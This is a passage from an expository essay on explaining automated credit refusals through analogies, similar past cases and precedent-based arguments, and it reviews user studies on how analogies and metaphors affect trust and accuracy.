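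The lender using Model A can still give reasons if it attributes them to the people who had them. The letter might read: "Our managers chose this software because they wanted fewer unpaid loans. It recommends refusing everyone with both a late payment and high debt, and we followed its recommendation." An applicant can then dispute the managers' aim, the rule, or the entries in her file, and she knows that the lender is responsible for all three.

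## Analogies, precedents and comparison with familiar cases

A lender can also explain a refusal by comparing it with an everyday situation or an earlier application. A comparison can convey in a few words how several facts fit together. But the applicant has to work out which parts of the comparison apply, and she may infer something false about the lender's model.

### What an analogy carries over

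In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner described an analogy as a mapping from a familiar source to a less familiar target. In her account, people mainly carry over the relations between things, not the properties of the things themselves. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system should infer that electrons go around a nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a cause and its effects, because these support further inferences.

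In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, using a comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls. The positive analogy is the properties they share, such as moving and colliding, the negative analogy is those they don't share, such as color, and the neutral analogy is those nobody has checked yet. When a lender explains its model by comparing it with something familiar, almost all of the comparison is neutral for an applicant who can't see inside the model.

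Model A refuses everyone with both a late payment and high debt, and nobody else. A good analogy for its refusal of the applicant might be:

"The model treats a late payment and high debt like two medicines that are dangerous together, so a pharmacist will sell you either one but not both. It treats a short time in the job like a vitamin in the same basket, which makes no difference."

The applicant can correctly infer that she would have got the loan without the late payment or without the high debt, and that longer tenure would not have helped. One difference between the cases is that the pharmacist wants to protect his customer, while Model A has no aims.

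A bad analogy can use accurate numbers:

"An airline turns away any suitcase over 20 kilograms. In yours, the late payment weighed 20 kilograms, the debt 20 and the short job tenure 5."

In the suitcase analogy, the weights are the applicant's Shapley values, and the limit is the 20 points she could lose before falling below the pass mark. She would infer that without the late payment her suitcase would still weigh 25 kilograms, which is over the limit, so the lender would still have refused her. In fact, Model A would have approved the loan without the late payment.

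The suitcase analogy fits Model B, the competing lender's formula, whose penalties add up as weights do. It misrepresents how the facts relate in Model A, which adds an extra penalty when they occur together. A lender can catch this kind of mistake by listing what a reader would infer from the analogy and running the model on each case.

### Analogies for the strength of evidence

Some analogies convey only how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that finds prostate cancer in a tissue sample because of "cribriform and fused glands." Few patients know what these are. The suggested explanation is that the glands are a definite sign of cancer, as a horn on the head is a definite sign of a unicorn. This tells the patient how strongly the glands indicate cancer without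 explaining what they are.

To collect such analogies, the researchers paid 100 crowdworkers to write six each. Half explained why a system had called a meal high or low in calories, and the other half explained why a system had recognized a room. They filled in six templates, which ranged from "definitely a sign of" (a trunk and an elephant) through "not sufficient to indicate" (a chair and a living room) to "contradicts" (water and electrical appliances). A trial run had shown that people soon ran out of ideas, so the researchers supplied a list of everyday subjects such as weather and sports.

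Five people with a knowledge of machine learning then rated about half of the 600 analogies. As the fuller account by He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, reports, 247 of the 358 valid ratings, or 69%, judged the analogy true, in some cases only after swapping its two terms. (The paper itself prints 79.7%, which doesn't match its counts.) The true ones received these average ratings out of 5:

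| Quality | Average |
|---|---|
| Familiarity of the things mentioned | 4.19 |
| Simplicity | 4.11 |
| Usefulness in other contexts | 3.52 |
| Helpfulness | 3.23 |
| Similarity of the relations | 3.01 |
| Match between the things compared | 2.66 |

The workers wrote simple sentences about familiar things but did worst on the mapping. Ratings for all five other qualities correlated positively with ratings for helpfulness, and simplicity had the strongest correlation (0.47). The same person gave all the ratings for an analogy, so a general liking for it could have raised them all.

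The raters also disagreed widely. One worker had compared lemon being seldom found in high-calorie food to hair being irrelevant for recognizing a human. Three raters gave the similarity of the relations 1 out of 5, one gave it 3 and one gave it 5. The rater who gave it 5 reasoned that calories are common to all food, as hair is common to nearly all people. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A lender therefore can't rely on one employee's opinion of whether an analogy will help its customers.

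#### The skin-cancer experiment

He, Balayn and colleagues then tested the best analogies on 280 people, most of whom said they knew nothing about skin cancer. Participants judged whether the lesion in each of 14 photographs was benign or malignant. They first answered alone, then saw a system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 14 photographs.

The system measured eight visual signs, such as a bluish-white veil, and multiplied the strength of each by a learned weight. If the product was at least 0.5 in size, the explanation called the sign strong evidence. If it was between 0.1 and 0.5, the explanation called it moderate evidence, and the program left out anything smaller. Participants saw one of five versions:

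- the advice alone;
- a list of signs, such as "absence of Streaks - type 1: strong evidence";
- sentences, for example that these streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence supports "benign";
- the same sentences, each followed by an analogy, such as that a beak is a definite sign of a bird;
- the same sentences, with the analogies hidden behind a button.

The third column of the table shows how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer. The fourth shows how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong.

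| Version | Right answers | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 63% | 53% | 32% |
| List of signs | 64% | 49% | 48% |
| Sentences | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| Sentences and analogies | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Sentences, analogies on request | 63% | 58% | 43% |

Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, and every group would have done better by following all the advice. But people who read the plain sentences switched to correct advice significantly more often than those who had the advice alone, the list of signs, or the sentences with analogies. The last comparison is the most informative because the two groups' explanations differed only in the analogies. Adding the analogies lowered the rate from 70% to 54%, almost as low as the rate for people with no explanation. The differences in resisting wrong advice could be due to chance. The analogies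 also did not help participants remember which signs pointed to which diagnosis.

The researchers suggest that people who found an analogy implausible trusted the system less and so rejected good advice. Only 24.5% of those who saw every analogy called them helpful, compared with 51.6% of those who could request them. One participant complained, "It was essentially saying water is wet." But the results only partly support the researchers' explanation. People who found the analogies more helpful reported more trust, but they were not significantly more likely to follow the advice.

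A simpler explanation may be that the analogies added nothing. "Definitely a sign of" already conveys the strength of the evidence, so the comparison with a beak only repeats it, and participants had to read four to seven such explanations per photograph. The comparison could also mislead, because an animal without a beak can't be a bird, whereas a malignant lesion may lack these streaks. Their absence makes cancer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

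The researchers think offering analogies on request may be a good design. This version had slightly better results than the one that always showed analogies, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also warn that a familiar comparison may persuade people more than the technical explanation behind it, which would make any error in that explanation more harmful.

### Analogies for a system's accuracy

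Analogies might be better suited to explaining a single figure, such as a system's accuracy. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this with 281 people. Participants decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure with a comparison to the reliability of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 or the punctuality of French trains.

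Neither the percentage nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the system. Those who saw a comparison made the right decision 48% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw the percentage alone (55%) or neither (54%). The system was right about seven of the ten applications, so all three groups would have made more right decisions by always following it.

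Participants liked the comparisons better when they knew the subject. On a five-point scale, they rated the weather forecast 3.74 for usefulness, the vaccine 3.34 and the trains 2.42. But knowing the subject didn't help them use the advice better. Some let their opinions of the subject affect their view of the system, including a participant who thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and expected the same of the system. In Hesse's terms, the lender wants to convey only the shared error rate, but the reader also applies her feelings about trains or vaccines.

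He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspect that the comparisons reminded people that the system could be wrong, and that people overestimated their own skill. But trust in the system was no lower in the group that saw comparisons, and the researchers didn't measure how skilled participants thought they were. In a further study, 248 people each saw comparisons from different subject areas, and again the comparisons were not enough to improve how people used the advice.

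A comparison can change how people judge a medical risk without making their judgment more accurate. In a study by Barilli and colleagues, people rated a risk of 1 in 100 at 3.5 out of 7 and a risk of 1 in 900 at 3.1. When the researchers compared the risks to drawing a red ball from a jar, the ratings fell to 2.5 and 2.1. Both risks seemed smaller, but people distinguished them no better than before. More familiar comparisons have done better. Galesic and colleagues compared a treatment's benefit to familiar effects, such as that of a car alarm on theft. The comparisons helped people who were good with numbers solve difficult medical problems more accurately, but people who were less good with numbers improved only on easy problems.

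### A similar past case as the explanation

A lender can explain a refusal by pointing to a real customer instead of an invented comparison: "Last year we refused someone whose file was much like yours." Hüllermeier (2020) describes this as explanation by similarity in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*. A program finds the past case closest to the new one and presents that case's outcome as the reason. It can also retrieve several close cases and report how many had each outcome, which roughly indicates how certain the prediction is.

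The difficulty is in deciding what counts as close. Suppose the program counts differences among Model A's three yes/no facts. Three kinds of past customer differ from the refused applicant in exactly one:

- late payment and high debt, with longer tenure: refused with 40 points;
- late payment and short tenure, with low debt: approved with 65 points;
- high debt and short tenure, with no late payment: approved with 65 points.

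The lender could cite any of the three cases as the most similar. If it followed the majority of them, the applicant would get the loan. Hüllermeier points out that a useful measure of similarity must weight features properly and allow for interactions between them. But a complicated measure can be hard to follow, and if the applicant can't see why the lender considers two files similar, she has little reason to accept one as an explanation of the other.

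#### Analogies between four cases

Hüllermeier proposes adding a second kind of comparison, which uses the differences between cases and has the form "a is to b as c is to d," where d is the case to explain. In one of his examples, the manager of a mathematics journal wants to know why a system rated it B instead of A. She learns that journal a is rated A, journal b is rated B, and the main difference between them is that a publishes 100 more articles a year. Journal c is also rated A and differs from hers in the same way. She can now see that a difference of 100 articles a year may decide the rating.

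For each feature, scaled from 0 to 1, the program measures how well the two differences match:

v = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

It uses this formula only if both differences have the same sign, and otherwise sets v to 0. It then averages v over all features, so a perfect analogy scores 1.

In two perfect analogies for the refused applicant, b has a late payment that a doesn't, just as the applicant has one that c doesn't.

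| Case a | Case b | Case c | Inference for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| high debt: approved | high debt, late payment: refused | high debt, short tenure: approved | refused |
| clean file: approved | late payment: approved | high debt, short tenure: approved | approved |

The analogy in the top row explains the refusal well because it shows that a late payment is decisive for people with high debt. The analogy in the bottom row fits just as closely but points to the wrong decision, since a late payment alone does not lead to refusal under Model A. The seven other kinds of applicant allow 12 perfect analogies for this case, of which six point to refusal and six to approval.

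The joint penalty causes this, as it caused the trouble with the suitcase. Hüllermeier's method assumes that the same difference has the same effect everywhere, which is often untrue of a model whose features interact. He calls his own evidence anecdotal and didn't test the method on readers. He also lists how to choose the best analogy as an open question.

He claims as one advantage that a program will nearly always find something to cite. His example has 172 journals, which give at most 172 similar cases but about five million ordered sets of three. This also gives an applicant reason to be cautious, because a lender with so many analogies to choose from could probably find one for almost any decision.

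### Arguing from precedents

When lawyers argue from precedent, one side cites a similar past case, the other points out a relevant difference, and the first explains why the difference shouldn't matter. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, turn this exchange into a method for explaining a model's output. The method requires the training cases, the model's output and a list of which facts, or factors, favor which outcome, but it works without access to the model's internals.

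Their main example is a dispute about trade secrets. The defendant bribed an employee to get the secret, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. These two factors favor the plaintiff. But the product can be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff had told outsiders about the secret, which favors the defendant. Suppose a model predicts that the plaintiff will win. The explanation proceeds as follows:

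1. The proponent, who defends the prediction, cites a precedent with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. In this precedent, the defendant deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. The information was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff had told outsiders.
2. The opponent points out what is missing from the new case, since nobody deceived the plaintiff, and what is new in it, since the product can be reverse-engineered. Both differences make the plaintiff's case weaker.
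3. The proponent plays down the differences by substitution. Bribery and deception are both dishonest ways to get a secret. A product that can be reverse-engineered and information available elsewhere both mean that others could have learned the secret anyway.
4. The opponent may also cite a counterexample, a case with bribery that the defendant won.
5. The proponent replies by making the substitutions in the original precedent. It now has exactly the same factors as the new case, so the counterexample no longer outweighs it.

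Instead of substituting one factor for another, the proponent may argue that one cancels another. For example, the bribery may outweigh the fact that the product can be reverse-engineered. The explanation is complete when the proponent can answer every possible objection. The reader can then see which assumptions the outcome depends on, such as that bribery is as bad as deception, and reject any she disagrees with.

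Sometimes the comparison needs no assumptions. If the lender refused an earlier customer who had a late payment and high debt but longer tenure, then the applicant, who has a late payment, high debt and short tenure, has an even weaker case. Prakken and Ratsma call such an outcome forced. The argument is sound here because every mark against an applicant lowers Model A's score.

#### A justification that misdescribes the model

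Prakken and Ratsma say their method justifies an output but doesn't explain how the model reached it. The difference matters when factors interact, because the method treats each factor as favoring one side regardless of the other factors.

Suppose Model A approves a customer with a late payment, low debt and longer tenure, and the only approved customer on file has short tenure but nothing else against them. The opponent would point to the new customer's late payment, and the proponent could reply that her longer tenure makes up for it. This plausible reply is false of Model A, which would have approved her with short tenure too. The late payment did no harm because her debt is low, but the method cannot express that one factor matters only in the presence of another.

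The researchers also tried the method on records of 8,124 mushrooms, 7,032 telephone customers and 500 applicants to a master's program. In over 90% of cases in each set, the proponent could cite a precedent with no relevant differences, so there was nothing to argue about. On average, between 77 and 106 precedents were equally good, which makes choosing one fairly arbitrary.

For the telephone customers, winning without argument was weak evidence that a prediction was correct. More than half of the records conflicted with that of another customer who had at least as strong a case for the same outcome but had the opposite one. When a separate model predicted which customers would leave, the proponent won without argument for 96.9% of the model's correct predictions and 93.5% of its wrong ones. The figures for the master's applicants were further apart, at 95.1% and 68.8%. A precedent is therefore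 better evidence that a decision is right when past decisions are consistent with each other.

Prakken and Ratsma didn't test their explanations on readers, but they cite an experiment suggesting that people consider a decision less just when it is explained with a past case than when it is explained in other ways. They add that people may have understood the case-based explanations better, and so noticed more to object to.

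### Comparison in moral judgment

People also use similar cases to decide whether someone acted wrongly. In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe "moral consistency reasoning". Someone condemns one action and accepts another, and a critic argues that the two are alike in every morally relevant way. The person must then find a relevant difference or change one of the judgments. This closely resembles the exchange over precedents, except that the cases can be imaginary and nobody needs a list of factors in advance.

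The lender refused people because of false entries and never phoned the bank to check. A critic might compare it to a landlord who rejects a tenant over a bad reference without noticing that it is about someone else with the same name. Most people would blame the landlord, so they should also blame the lender. The lender might prefer a comparison with a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast, since people accept some false alarms for the sake of safety.

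Both comparisons involve acting on a signal that is sometimes wrong, but they differ in whether someone could easily have checked it first. The landlord and the lender could both have done so, which makes the landlord the better analogy for judging blame. The smoke alarm fits only the software, which can't phone anyone to check.

#### Metaphors for AI systems

A metaphor can change people's opinion of a system even when its behavior stays the same. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a trip with what they believed was an AI system, though a person secretly wrote its replies. Participants first read a metaphor that suggested high or low competence, such as a trained professional or a toddler. After using the system, people who had read a metaphor for low competence rated it more favorably, probably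 because they had expected less. But when other people were asked which systems they would like to try, they preferred those with metaphors for high competence and warmth.

A lender that called its software "our expert underwriter" might therefore attract applicants and then disappoint them. But the experiment involved a helpful assistant, and a refused applicant may react differently. It also measured how people rated the system and did not measure whether they thought the system had acted intentionally.

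The closest evidence on intent comes from a 2023 study in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who expected caring motives found it more trustworthy and empathetic. This shows that a description can influence how people interpret a machine's behavior, but the researchers described the motives directly rather than through an analogy.

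None of the experiments with analogies described here measured whether people thought a system had acted intentionally or who they thought deserved blame for its decision. The effect of analogies on judgments of intent in automated decisions is therefore largely untested, and it can't be inferred from the results on trust and accuracy.

Gentner's theory suggests what to test. A letter could compare Model A to a doorman who turns some people away or to a sieve that holds some grains back. Both comparisons convey that the model lets only some applicants through. But a doorman's refusal is connected to his opinion of the guest and his wish to avoid trouble, and people tend to carry over such a connected system as a whole. If the theory holds here, readers of the doorman letter should be more likely than readers of the sieve letter to say that the model refused the applicant intentionally. An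 experiment could give both letters to people along with the same facts about the refusal, then ask them what the model intended, what the managers intended and whom they blame.
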